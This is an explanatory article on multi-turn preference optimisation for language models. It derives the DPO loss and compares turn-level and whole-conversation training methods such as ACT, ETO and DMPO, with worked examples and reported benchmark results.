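# Multi-turn preference optimisation: training language models on comparisons between conversations

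## How preference training works, and what changes when a conversation has many turns

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A judge, either a person or another model, looks at two outputs that start from the same point and marks one as better. Training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the better one. Researchers developed the method for single replies, where the judge compares two answers to one prompt. Multi-turn preference optimisation extends it to conversations, where the user responds and the quality of a reply can depend on the messages that follow it.

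Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a trip to Lisbon and gives no dates. The assistant can guess and book the coming weekend, or it can ask when the user wants to travel. A rater comparing the two replies sees only a finished booking and a question. The guess saves a turn if the user meant the coming weekend, but otherwise leaves them with flights to cancel. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same case in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* to argue against judging turns in isolation, because a rater cannot know whether answering or asking is better without seeing how the user reacts and what the chatbot does next.

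Conventional labels may push models towards guessing. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that raters who see only the conversation so far prefer a complete but presumptuous answer to a question. To test a remedy, they simulated several users for each ambiguous factual question, each with a different answer in mind. Every simulated user responded to the model's clarifying question, which was scored by the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected. Direct answers won ties, so that the model would not learn to ask needlessly. Training on these labels raised F1, a measure of how well the model's answers match the expected ones, by 4 to 5% over training on standard labels for three base models. The expected answers were only a few words long, so success was much easier to check than it would be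 for a task like planning a holiday.

In the simulations of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), fifteen models performed 39% worse on average across six generation tasks when the user revealed the task bit by bit than when one message contained all of it. The models often guessed the missing details early and then relied too heavily on those guesses. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes this diagnosis, arguing that tentative early answers are not simply errors and that the benchmark's simulated users were passive and let wrong assumptions pass without correction. Whether a guess counts as a fault therefore depends partly on the user.

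### From a comparison to a training loss

The model being trained is called the policy, π. Given the conversation so far, x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible reply y. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. A preference pair consists of two replies to the same x: y_c, which the judge chose, and y_r, which the judge rejected.

Learning from such pairs requires an assumption that connects verdicts with quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every reply a hidden reward r(x, y), and takes the probability that the judge prefers A to B to be the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards:

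P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two replies have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises that to 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged. The model also places all replies on one scale, so it cannot represent a judge who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption potentially limiting, and their main algorithm works directly with preference probabilities.

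In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to find the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The average E is over prompts and replies sampled from the policy. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over those replies of the log-ratio, log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

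Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to optimise this objective with a single classification loss on the pairs, without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. This is DPO. The derivation begins by solving the objective for its best policy. Writing the KL term as an average log-ratio and dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of

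log [ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not generally sum to 1 over all replies. Their sum is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Dividing the denominator by Z(x) makes it a proper distribution and leaves behind only a term, −log Z(x), that the policy cannot affect. Since a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide, the optimal policy is

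π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy is the reference policy with every reply reweighted by its reward. Suppose only two replies to the trip request exist, the reference policy guesses with probability 0.8 and asks with probability 0.2, and the rewards are 0 for guessing and 1 for asking. With β = 1, Z(x) is 0.8 + 0.2 × 2.718 = 1.34, and the optimal policy asks about 40% of the time. With β = 0.1, it asks more than 99.9% of the time. For a real language model, the sum in Z(x) runs over every possible text, and estimating it takes too much computation to be practical.

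DPO avoids the sum. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log [ π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The next step is to put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model for y_c and y_r. Both replies answer the same x, so β · log Z(x) appears in both rewards and drops out of their difference. What remains is a preference probability that contains only the two policies. Replacing π_opt with the trainable policy π and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

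L = −log σ( β · log [ π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ] − β · log [ π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ] )

Dropping Z(x) loses nothing here, because rewards that differ only by an amount depending on x lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy. But Z(x) cancels only when x is shared, and Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that the cancellation fails over several turns.

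Suppose β is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. Partway through training, the chosen reply has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference policy. The rejected reply has a log-ratio of −1, so it is about 0.37 times as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The sigmoid of 0.3 is 0.574, so the policy's implied probability that the judge prefers the chosen reply is 57.4%, and the loss is −ln 0.574, or about 0.55. At the start of training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69. For the implied probability to reach 90%, the gap between the log-ratios would have to widen from 3 to about 22.

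Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is scaled by β times a weight, which in this example is 1 − 0.574 = 0.426. If the log-ratios were swapped, so that the rejected reply had the higher one, the weight would be 0.574, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

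The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. A log-ratio of −1 for the chosen reply and −4 for the rejected one gives the same margin of 0.3 as +2 and −1, even though in the first case the chosen reply has become less probable than it was before training. Lambert describes this as a subtle risk of DPO in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF and post-training, and shows it happening in a real training run. He also says that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. DPO remains common in open recipes, including *Olmo 3* (2025), which added synthetic multi-turn conversations to its DPO data.

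### A conversation as a decision process

In the derivation, x can be a conversation history of any length, and adding such examples to the training data helps. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, had a judge compare each model's reply to a request late in a conversation with the same model's reply to the equivalent request on its own. The late requests could be answered without the earlier turns, but for nine of the ten chat models, the late reply won less than half of the comparisons. For a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, adding 20,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations to the preference data raised this win rate from 35.0% to 44.2%.

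Single-turn preference training treats the conversation so far as fixed text and ignores what follows the reply. In a conversation, the reply changes what the user says next. Long before today's chatbots, *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) described a dialogue system as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices in which each choice, together with chance, determines the next situation. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) sets up the same kind of process for language models.

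At turn h, the history s_h contains every message up to and including the user's latest. The policy writes a reply y_h, which is the action. The user's next message, x_(h+1), is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the history and the reply but that the policy does not control. Adding y_h and x_(h+1) to the end of s_h gives the next history. After H turns, the judge gives the conversation a reward or compares it with another finished conversation. Ordinary DPO is the special case H = 1, in which no user message follows the reply.

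The user is therefore the environment in which the policy acts. Since real users are expensive to recruit, researchers often use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user's part. The simulator usually has information that the assistant lacks. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the simulator discloses details such as locations and dates only when the agent asks for them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) give the simulator and the judge the same statement of what the user wants, while the assistant has to work it out from the messages. In the Lisbon example, that statement would include the dates.

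A rollout continues a conversation from a given point to its end, with the policy writing the assistant's turns and a user or simulator writing the rest. Going back to an earlier point is trivial with text, as Gao and colleagues note: one feeds the same partial conversation to the model again and lets it produce a different continuation. Rollouts give meaning to two quantities that recur throughout this literature. The Q-value of a reply is the average final reward if the policy gives that reply now and then carries on as usual. The value of a history is the average of the Q-values of the replies the policy might give there:

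Q^π(s, y) = E[ final reward | history s, reply y, then policy π to the end ]

V^π(s) = E[ Q^π(s, y) ], with y drawn from π(· | s)

The figures in this version of the trip example are invented. A guess is right 10% of the time, which gives a final reward of 1. Otherwise the user has to correct it, and the final reward is 0.4. A question gets an answer 80% of the time, and the final reward is then 0.9, slightly below 1 because of the extra turn. The remaining users give up, and the reward is 0. The Q-value of guessing is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, and the Q-value of asking is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the policy guesses 75% of the time and asks otherwise, the value of the history is 0.75 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.525.

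When the judge compares conversations without scoring them, there is no final reward to average. Lang and colleagues instead use the probability that the judge prefers the finished conversation to one from a comparison policy, minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The comparison policy starts from the beginning of the conversation rather than from s, so a reply is judged against conversations that never reached s.

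### Three difficulties and four responses

When the judgement comes at the end of a conversation, training has to determine which turns were responsible for it, a problem known as credit assignment. *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that when a completed transaction is the only measure of success, optimisation becomes inefficient and can settle on fluent talk that neglects the procedure the agent should follow. Judging each turn separately does not remove the problem. Lang and colleagues give the example of a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks like a mistake in isolation but may be a sensible part of a strategy to raise the sale price.

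The policy's earlier replies also become part of the context for its later ones. Suppose an assistant annoys the user at turn one by guessing what they want instead of asking. If its training conversations came from a model that asked, few of them will include annoyed users, so the assistant will have had little training for turn two. This mismatch between the training conversations and the ones the policy produces is called covariate shift.

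Chance also affects the labels. With the figures above, asking is clearly better on average, but if one runs a single rollout from each reply and labels the higher-scoring reply as chosen, guessing wins 28% of the time, either because the guess was lucky or because the user who got the question gave up. Averaging over more rollouts reduces this noise but takes more computation. A predictable user simulator also reduces it, but by leaving out variation that real users show. Suh and colleagues observe that language models playing the user respond almost deterministically, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience, so an assistant may learn to handle only a narrow range of the conversations it will meet.

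Researchers have responded with four main views of what to compare:

- Compare single replies, with the earlier conversation as fixed context, as in *EngGPT2* (2026), where a conversation with n assistant messages yields n separate training samples.
- Compare whole conversations, and make all the assistant's turns in the better one more probable relative to those in the worse one, as Shi and colleagues do.
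- Compare only what follows a branch point, the turn at which two conversations with the same history first differ, as Gao and colleagues do with complete rollouts and *SDPO* (2025) does with shorter segments.
- Train or prompt a judge to assess finished conversations, and use reinforcement learning to improve the policy against its verdicts, as Lang and colleagues and Suh and colleagues do.

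## Training one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation as context

The simplest way to apply preference training to conversations is to treat the conversation so far as one long prompt. At turn h, the judge compares two candidates for the assistant's next message, and the history s_h replaces x in the DPO loss. The assistant's earlier messages appear only in s_h, so the model conditions on them but the loss does not make them more or less probable. Both replies answer the same history, so the partition function Z(s_h) cancels however long the history is. Any software that can train on a prompt and two replies can use this data unchanged. Labelling also takes little effort, because a judge who has read the history once has only two messages to compare, and a single conversation can supply a pair at each turn.

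### Last-turn training

The dialogues in the original DPO experiments came from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers produced them. Each worker chatted with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons.

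Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 transcripts from this collection. Each ends in two replies and a label for the preferred one, and the loss covers only that final pair. Earlier turns in the same conversation may also have labels. The counts that Bai and colleagues give for their datasets add up to about 162,000 comparisons, which suggests that each comparison became its own transcript, cut off at the point where the worker chose.

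Longer histories did not make these choices much harder to predict. Bai and colleagues' reward models were somewhat more accurate on the first exchange than on later ones, but their accuracy hardly changed after that. How the histories were produced mattered more. In a second set of conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and always continued from the more harmful of the two replies offered, so the conversations got worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues believe this made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend continuing from the better reply.

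Preference pairs that differ only in the last assistant turn are still common. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judged each sample, comparing only the last assistant turn. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) describes a fully synthetic version in which a model writes conversations of one to three turns and answers the last user message twice with different random seeds. After filtering, 105,128 helpfulness conversations remained.

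Graf and colleagues turned single-turn pairs into multi-turn ones. They took a prompt that already had a chosen and a rejected reply, and generated related or reworded requests to go before it. This improved replies late in a conversation and had almost no effect on single-turn ability. With 20,000 added conversations, the score on an instruction-following test went from 82.6 to 82.8, and the score on a knowledge test stayed at 68.0. When they used similar conversations for supervised fine-tuning instead, both scores fell by four points or more.

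### One training example for every assistant turn

Developers can extract several pairs from one existing conversation. For the Italian model *EngGPT2*, they turned a conversation with four assistant messages into four inputs. The first ended with the first user message, and the fourth contained three complete exchanges and the fourth user message. Two models, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, then wrote candidate replies for each input. Graf and colleagues used the same two models for some of their pairs and counted the larger model's reply as chosen, so these pairs didn't need a judge.

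Training on each reply separately multiplies the amount of text to process. In a conversation of ten exchanges with 100 tokens in every message, the whole conversation has 2,000 tokens, but the ten histories add up to 10,000, and the model has to process each history with two different replies. *EngGPT2* halved the maximum input length to 16,000 tokens for this stage because paired examples took up so much memory. The stage used TRL, a standard training library, and a variant of the DPO loss called APO.

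Scores rose from 50.7 to 57.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and from 53 to 70 on the 2026 problems of the AIME mathematics competition. Part of the gain may come from the developers averaging the weights of several checkpoints at the end of the stage. Neither benchmark involves a conversation, so neither measures whether the pairs from later turns improved the model's replies in later turns.

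Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, had more than one quality to improve, since a spoken reply can be sensible and still sound bad. They took histories from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between people. For each turn, the system generated ten candidate texts, and for each text ten spoken versions. From these candidates they built four separate sets of pairs, 165,700 in all:

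- For meaning, a language model scored the texts for coherence and relevance, and a filter caught repetitive ones.
- For audio quality, an automatic estimator picked the most and least natural-sounding versions.
- For intelligibility, a speech recogniser transcribed the audio, and the versions with fewer errors won.
- For emotion, the version closest to the human speaker's tone won.

In the last three sets, both sides of a pair contain the same words. This makes the text part of the shared context, so the loss can only change how the system says it.

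Training on the meaning pairs alone raised the average score from a language-model judge from 6.18 to 6.33 out of 10, and the share of replies scoring below 5 fell from 10.2% to 7.1%. Training on the audio pairs alone raised the naturalness score from 2.16 to 3.06. Combining the meaning, audio and intelligibility pairs kept most of these gains and cut the word error rate from 6.1 to 1.0, lower than with intelligibility pairs alone. Training on the emotion pairs alone improved the system's average rank for emotional match from 2.29 to 1.98, but in the full mixture the rank worsened to 3.00. Arora and colleagues suspect that the judge of meaning gives higher scores to safe, generic replies, and they saw some that did little to advance the conversation. No people rated the replies, and the judges used in training and testing came from the same model family.

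### Action-based contrastive self-training

Two replies sampled from the same model often differ only in wording. Action-based contrastive self-training (ACT) pairs replies that take different actions. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Learning to Clarify* for assistants that must either ask a clarifying question or answer at once. Training starts from a small set of conversations in which both the right action at each turn and the eventual right answer are known.

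1. The reply in the dataset becomes the chosen one, and a strong model writes a rejected reply that takes the opposite action. One user asks a database assistant for information about airports related to a certain aircraft. The chosen reply asks what information the user wants, and the rejected one is a database query based on a guess.
2. During training, the current policy writes its own reply to the same history. A prompted language model classifies it as a question or an answer.
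3. If the policy took the wrong action, its reply replaces the rejected one.
4. If it took the right action, the conversation continues. A user simulator, which has a summary of the user's goal, responds to any question, and the policy carries on until it gives an answer.
5. If that answer is right, the whole simulated exchange replaces the chosen reply. If it is wrong, the exchange replaces the rejected reply. The user in the example wanted an average number of passengers, so an exchange ending in a query for the maximum counts as rejected.
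6. The policy takes a DPO step on the updated pairs, and the process repeats with the next batch.

Step 5 compares more than single replies. The two sides still start from the same history, but one may include a simulated user's message, and the cancellation argument for two replies does not automatically cover a user's random response. The credit assignment problem also returns, because when a good question leads to a wrong query, the loss makes both less probable.

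Chen and colleagues tuned Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 50 to 250 conversations from each of three tasks. The tasks were answering questions about financial tables and text (PACIFIC), reading comprehension (Abg-CoQA), and writing database queries (AmbigSQL, which they built). For their DPO baseline, they took chosen replies from a larger Gemini model and rejected replies from a smaller one, without controlling the action. The scores below are for the final answer, after any simulated clarification, and range from 0 to 100.

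| Task and measure | Training conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC, overlap with the correct answer | 50 | 61.3 | 45.2 | 61.9 |
| PACIFIC, overlap with the correct answer | 250 | 63.3 | 62.5 | 65.7 |
| Abg-CoQA, similarity to the correct answer | 50 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 68.8 |
| Abg-CoQA, similarity to the correct answer | 250 | 59.8 | 70.9 | 75.1 |
| AmbigSQL, queries with the correct result | 50 | 21.9 | 35.9 | 43.6 |
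| AmbigSQL, queries with the correct result | 250 | 51.0 | 47.0 | 52.3 |

ACT leads in every row, though sometimes by very little. Its largest lead over supervised fine-tuning, on AmbigSQL with 50 conversations, nearly disappears at 250. Supervised fine-tuning on all 14,000 available conversations reached 63.1. ACT seems most useful when data is scarce, the situation it was designed for.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of ACT in an ablation on PACIFIC with 50 conversations. On answers that followed a clarifying question, full ACT scored 57.2, compared with 50.1 without the simulated continuations and 40.5 without the policy's own replies as well. That last version is ordinary DPO on the fixed question-and-answer pairs, and it scored lower than supervised fine-tuning, at 43.5. The simulation barely affected how well the model chose between asking and answering (82.2 with it, 81.4 without),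 so its main benefit was teaching the model to use what the user told it. All of this depends on tasks with a checkable answer, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets' labels for when a question is needed may be wrong.

### A judge who cannot see what follows

The case against labelling one reply at a time is that judges have to choose before seeing what a clarifying question leads to. Crowdworkers using the interface of Bai and colleagues saw how the conversation continued only after choosing, and it continued only from the reply they chose. Adding more judges, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, averages out individual quirks but doesn't correct an error that all the judges make because they lack the same information.

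Zhang and colleagues used an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, to judge clarifying questions. Training with DPO on its labels raised F1 by 2.4 points for Llama 2 and 0.7 for Gemma, but lowered it by 0.6 for Llama 3. The reward model's scores reflected how well a question read, but apparently gave little indication of whether it would help.

Defenders of turn-level training can answer that the fault is in the label rather than the training example, since the judge can consider how the conversation continues before labelling. Zhang and colleagues used their simulated users to rank six candidate questions for each request, then ran ordinary DPO on pairs of questions that shared one history, leaving out the simulated turns. The same three models gained 6.9, 5.1 and 5.0 points with these labels. In the Lisbon example, such a label compares the Q-values of asking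 and guessing rather than how the two messages look. ACT makes a similar check but keeps the simulated turns in the pair.

These labels take more computation to produce, since each candidate needs at least one rollout, and they are valid only for the model that continues the conversation. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model to give the final answers. When they merged it with the question-asking model, F1 for Llama 2 fell from 32.8 to 28.7. The gain over supervised fine-tuning was also smaller, at 0.9 to 4.3 points, for models that could choose between asking a question and answering directly.

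### Histories that another model wrote

The second objection, covariate shift, would stand even if every label were correct. Let μ be the model, or the people, who wrote the assistant's side of the training conversations. The shift is the difference between the histories that μ produces and those that the policy produces. Since users follow the same behaviour in both cases, their messages drop out of the comparison, and the probability of a given history under the policy, divided by its probability under μ, is

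Π_(i<h) π(y_i | s_i) / μ(y_i | s_i)

The product runs over the assistant's earlier replies. At the first turn there are none, so the ratio is 1 and there is no shift. After that, differences can build up. If one in five of the policy's replies at every turn is of a kind that the training histories lack, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of its conversations are still free of such replies by the sixth turn. Gao and colleagues measured a drop in performance mainly at later turns, and conclude that a low training error on histories the policy didn't produce does not guarantee good performance in a live conversation.

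All the systems described above are exposed to covariate shift. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on conversations with much larger models. They first fine-tuned it on the chosen replies, which brings the policy closer to μ, but preference training then moves it away again. Their dialogue test used only single-exchange conversations, where covariate shift cannot occur. *EngGPT2* took every history from the supervised fine-tuning data to keep the two stages consistent, but larger models had written a substantial part of that data. In Graf and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4 wrote the earlier assistant turns for every model tested, so their good results for last-turn training do not show how well a model continues from its own earlier replies.

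Looking ahead when labelling does not solve this problem, because a better label can still be attached to a history that the policy would rarely produce. ACT solves part of it, because the simulated turns include the policy's own replies, but each simulation still starts from a history in the dataset. The loss does not require such histories, so the current policy can write the earlier turns too, as in the last phase of data collection by Bai and colleagues, when crowdworkers talked to models that the team updated roughly every week.

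## Comparing whole conversations

Turn-level training treats the assistant's earlier messages as fixed context, whereas whole-conversation DPO trains on them too. A judge picks the better of two finished conversations, and the loss includes every assistant message in both. For the Lisbon request, the judge no longer has to predict what a clarifying question would lead to, because the transcript contains the user's answer and the booking. The drawback is that the judge gives a single verdict for all the turns rather than one for each.

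### Adding up the log-ratios

Training on a pair of conversations takes four steps:

1. From one starting history, usually the user's first message or a task description, the policy and the user (or a simulator) carry on to the end. They do this at least twice.
2. The judge picks a better and a worse conversation.
3. The training software computes a log-ratio for each assistant message. A mask keeps the user's words out of the calculation.
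4. The software adds up the log-ratios in each conversation and puts the two totals into the DPO loss, in place of the log-ratios of two single replies.

With the assistant's turns numbered from t = 0, and ℓ_t as the log-ratio at turn t, the loss for one pair is

ℓ_t = log [ π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ]

L = −log σ( β · Σ_chosen ℓ_t − β · Σ_rejected ℓ_t )

Each sum covers all the assistant's turns in one conversation, and the two conversations may differ in length.

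The mask excludes the user's messages because their probabilities cancel. The probability of a conversation is the product of the policy's probabilities for its own replies and the user's probabilities for the messages in between. Dividing by the same product for the reference policy cancels the user's part, as it does when measuring covariate shift. Without the mask, the loss would also contain the model's probabilities for the user's messages, and the model would learn to imitate users. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, note that some earlier work treated messages from outside as if the model had written them.

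The model can compute the probabilities of all the turns in a conversation in one pass, without processing a separate history for each turn. But comparing two whole conversations gives only one label, whereas turn-level training can use a label at every turn.

The update has the same form as in ordinary DPO, with one weight for the whole pair. If the assistant made a mistake in its second turn but recovered and won the comparison, the update reinforces both the mistake and the recovery. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) applies this loss to reasoning agents and describes the supervision as coarse.

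### Learning from failed attempts

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used this loss to train agents to shop on a simulated website, do school science experiments in a text world and do simulated household chores. A program takes the user's place and returns the result of each action. The method, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), starts with supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations. The fine-tuned agent then attempts each training task once, and the environment scores the attempt from 0 to 1. Song and colleagues pair each attempt with the expert's demonstration of the same task, count the higher-scoring one as chosen, and discard ties. After training on these pairs, the agent can try the tasks again to supply new failures. Song and colleagues ran two rounds for shopping and science and one for the chores.

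They write the loss with u for the task instruction and e for everything that follows:

L_ETO = −log σ( β · log [ π(e_c | u) / π(e_r | u) ] − β · log [ π_ref(e_c | u) / π_ref(e_r | u) ] )

Since π(e | u) is the product of the policy's probabilities for its own actions, this is the summed loss above with its terms in a different order.

On variations of the science tasks absent from training, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 53.0 out of 100 after supervised fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on its own successes raised the score to 54.3, whereas ETO raised it to 65.0. On the shopping tasks, the three scores were 63.1, 63.6 and 67.4. The failures used in ETO therefore seem to supply information that extra successes do not.

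Song and colleagues describe the aim as making successful conversations more probable and failed ones less probable, but training may lower the probability of both, as it may with single replies. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show why in *From r to Q*. The log-ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's, averaged over the reference policy's outputs, equals minus a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. ETO's first reference policy is a model fine-tuned on expert demonstrations, and most pairs use those same demonstrations as the chosen conversation. To the extent that this model reproduces the experts' behaviour, the demonstrations should become less probable on average as training moves the policy away from the reference.

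### Does the partition function cancel?

Song and colleagues derive their loss by treating the whole conversation as one choice. The optimal policy then reweights entire conversations by their reward, and the partition function Z(u) depends only on the instruction. Both conversations in a pair share the instruction, so Z(u) cancels as it does in ordinary DPO.

An assistant chooses only its own half of the conversation. In the trip example, 80% of users answer the clarifying question. With β = 1, reweighting whole conversations by their reward would require 91% to answer it, which no policy can bring about. This problem would disappear if the assistant's message fully determined the user's response, because choosing the replies would then determine the whole conversation. *DRIFT* (2026) proves the same reweighting formula for whole conversations under what it calls a deterministic protocol.

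Shi and colleagues object to ETO's loss on other grounds. If the KL penalty applies to the policy at each turn, each history has its own partition function, Z(s). Two conversations start from the same history but usually have different histories after the first reply. The terms containing Z(s) then no longer match, so Shi and colleagues conclude that the DPO loss is unsuited to multi-turn tasks.

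### DMPO's derivation

Their alternative, direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO), moves the penalty from the policy to the situations in which the policy ends up. The state-action occupancy measure, d^π(s, y), is the share of policy π's turns in which it meets history s and gives reply y, with later turns counting for less:

d^π(s, y) = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ^T) · Σ_t γ^t · P( s_t = s and y_t = y | π )

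Here T is the number of assistant turns and γ is the discount factor, which is between 0 and 1. The fraction at the front makes the shares add up to 1. Shi and colleagues borrow the idea from imitation learning, where a penalty on occupancy counters covariate shift by favouring actions that lead back to familiar situations.

DMPO maximises the average reward under d^π minus β times the KL divergence between d^π and the reference policy's occupancy, d^ref. This is the objective for single replies with occupancy in place of the policy, so the same algebra gives

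r(s, y) = β · log [ d^opt(s, y) / d^ref(s, y) ] + β · log Z

The occupancy measure is one distribution over all combinations of history and reply, so they all share one Z. However, Z still does not cancel between conversations of different lengths. Shi and colleagues assume that the judge compares discounted sums of rewards, Σ γ^t · r(s_t, y_t), and a longer conversation adds more copies of log Z to its sum. They therefore multiply each sum by (1 − γ) / (1 − γ^T), which makes the discounts in each conversation add up to 1. Each side then contains β · log Z once, so it cancels.

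It remains to express occupancy in terms of the policy. A history contains everything said so far, so the policy can reach s_t only by having written every earlier reply in it. The occupancy of (s_t, y_t) is therefore a product of the discount, the user's probabilities and the policy's probabilities for replies 0 to t. Dividing by the reference policy's occupancy leaves

log [ d^π(s_t, y_t) / d^ref(s_t, y_t) ] = ℓ_0 + ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_t

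In the formula as Shi and colleagues print it, the product of policy probabilities stops at turn t − 1, but their final weights also need the factor for turn t. With that factor, ℓ_t enters the total at turn t and again at every later turn. Collecting these terms gives its weight:

φ(t, T) = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ^T) · ( γ^t + γ^(t+1) + … + γ^(T−1) ) = γ^t · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

L_DMPO = −log σ( β · Σ_chosen φ(t, T_c) · ℓ_t − β · Σ_rejected φ(t, T_r) · ℓ_t )

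T_c and T_r are the numbers of assistant turns in the chosen and rejected conversations. The result differs from ETO's loss only in the weights φ. The first turn always has weight 1, and each later turn has a smaller weight than the one before. As γ approaches 0, the loss approaches ordinary DPO on the first reply. As γ approaches 1, the weights approach (T − t) / T, so in a three-turn conversation they approach 1, 2/3 and 1/3. With more than one turn, no value of γ reduces the loss to ETO's unweighted sum.

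Some later papers write the weights differently. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), which applies DMPO to agents that use the command line, has the same formula but numbers turns from 1. *SDPO* leaves out the factor γ^t when it restates the loss. Without that factor, every weight approaches 1 as γ approaches 0, so the loss reduces to the plain sum, whereas the original reduces to first-turn DPO.

### How length affects the margin

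Suppose the chosen conversation has three assistant turns, with log-ratios of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the rejected one has five, each with a log-ratio of −0.2. The unweighted totals are 2.0 and −1.0, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.30. With γ = 0.9, DMPO's weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.30 for the chosen conversation and 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16 for the rejected one. The weighted totals are 1.46 and −0.56, so the margin falls to about 0.20.

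Shi and colleagues call this length normalisation, but the weights still add up to more in a longer conversation (1.93 for the three turns and 2.79 for the five). In *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) noticed the problem while training an assistant that calls software tools. The assistant has to ask for missing details before a call and decline requests that no tool can serve. In their pairs about missing details, the chosen conversations averaged 4.11 turns and the rejected ones 2.80, because the rejected assistant skipped questions. In the pairs about impossible requests, the chosen conversations averaged 1.00 turns and the rejected ones 2.33. Jung and colleagues argue that these consistent length differences bias the margin, so they divide each weight by the sum of the weights in its conversation. Their version of φ also omits the factor γ^t.

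*When and What to Teach* (2026), on agents that use websites, takes a simpler course and averages the log-probabilities over turns. These are the results of all four rules for the same example:

| Rule for combining turns | Chosen total | Rejected total | Margin, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.30 |
| DMPO weights, γ = 0.9 | 1.46 | −0.56 | 0.20 |
| Jung and colleagues' weights, γ = 0.9 | 0.74 | −0.20 | 0.09 |
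| Average over turns | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.09 |

A larger β could restore the overall size of the margins, but the rules would still differ in how much weight they give to long conversations relative to short ones, and to the opening of a conversation relative to its end.

Jung and colleagues tested the weights by adding them one part at a time. They also tried subtracting a fixed amount from the margin, so that a pair needs a larger margin before its loss becomes small. The scores below are the shares of test cases in which the assistant correctly asked for missing details or declined an impossible request.

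| Training | Asks for missing details | Declines impossible requests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.639 | 0.826 |
| Plain sum | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| With φ | 0.778 | 0.870 |
| With φ divided by its total | 0.833 | 0.870 |
| With φ divided by its total, and a fixed margin | 0.917 | 0.913 |

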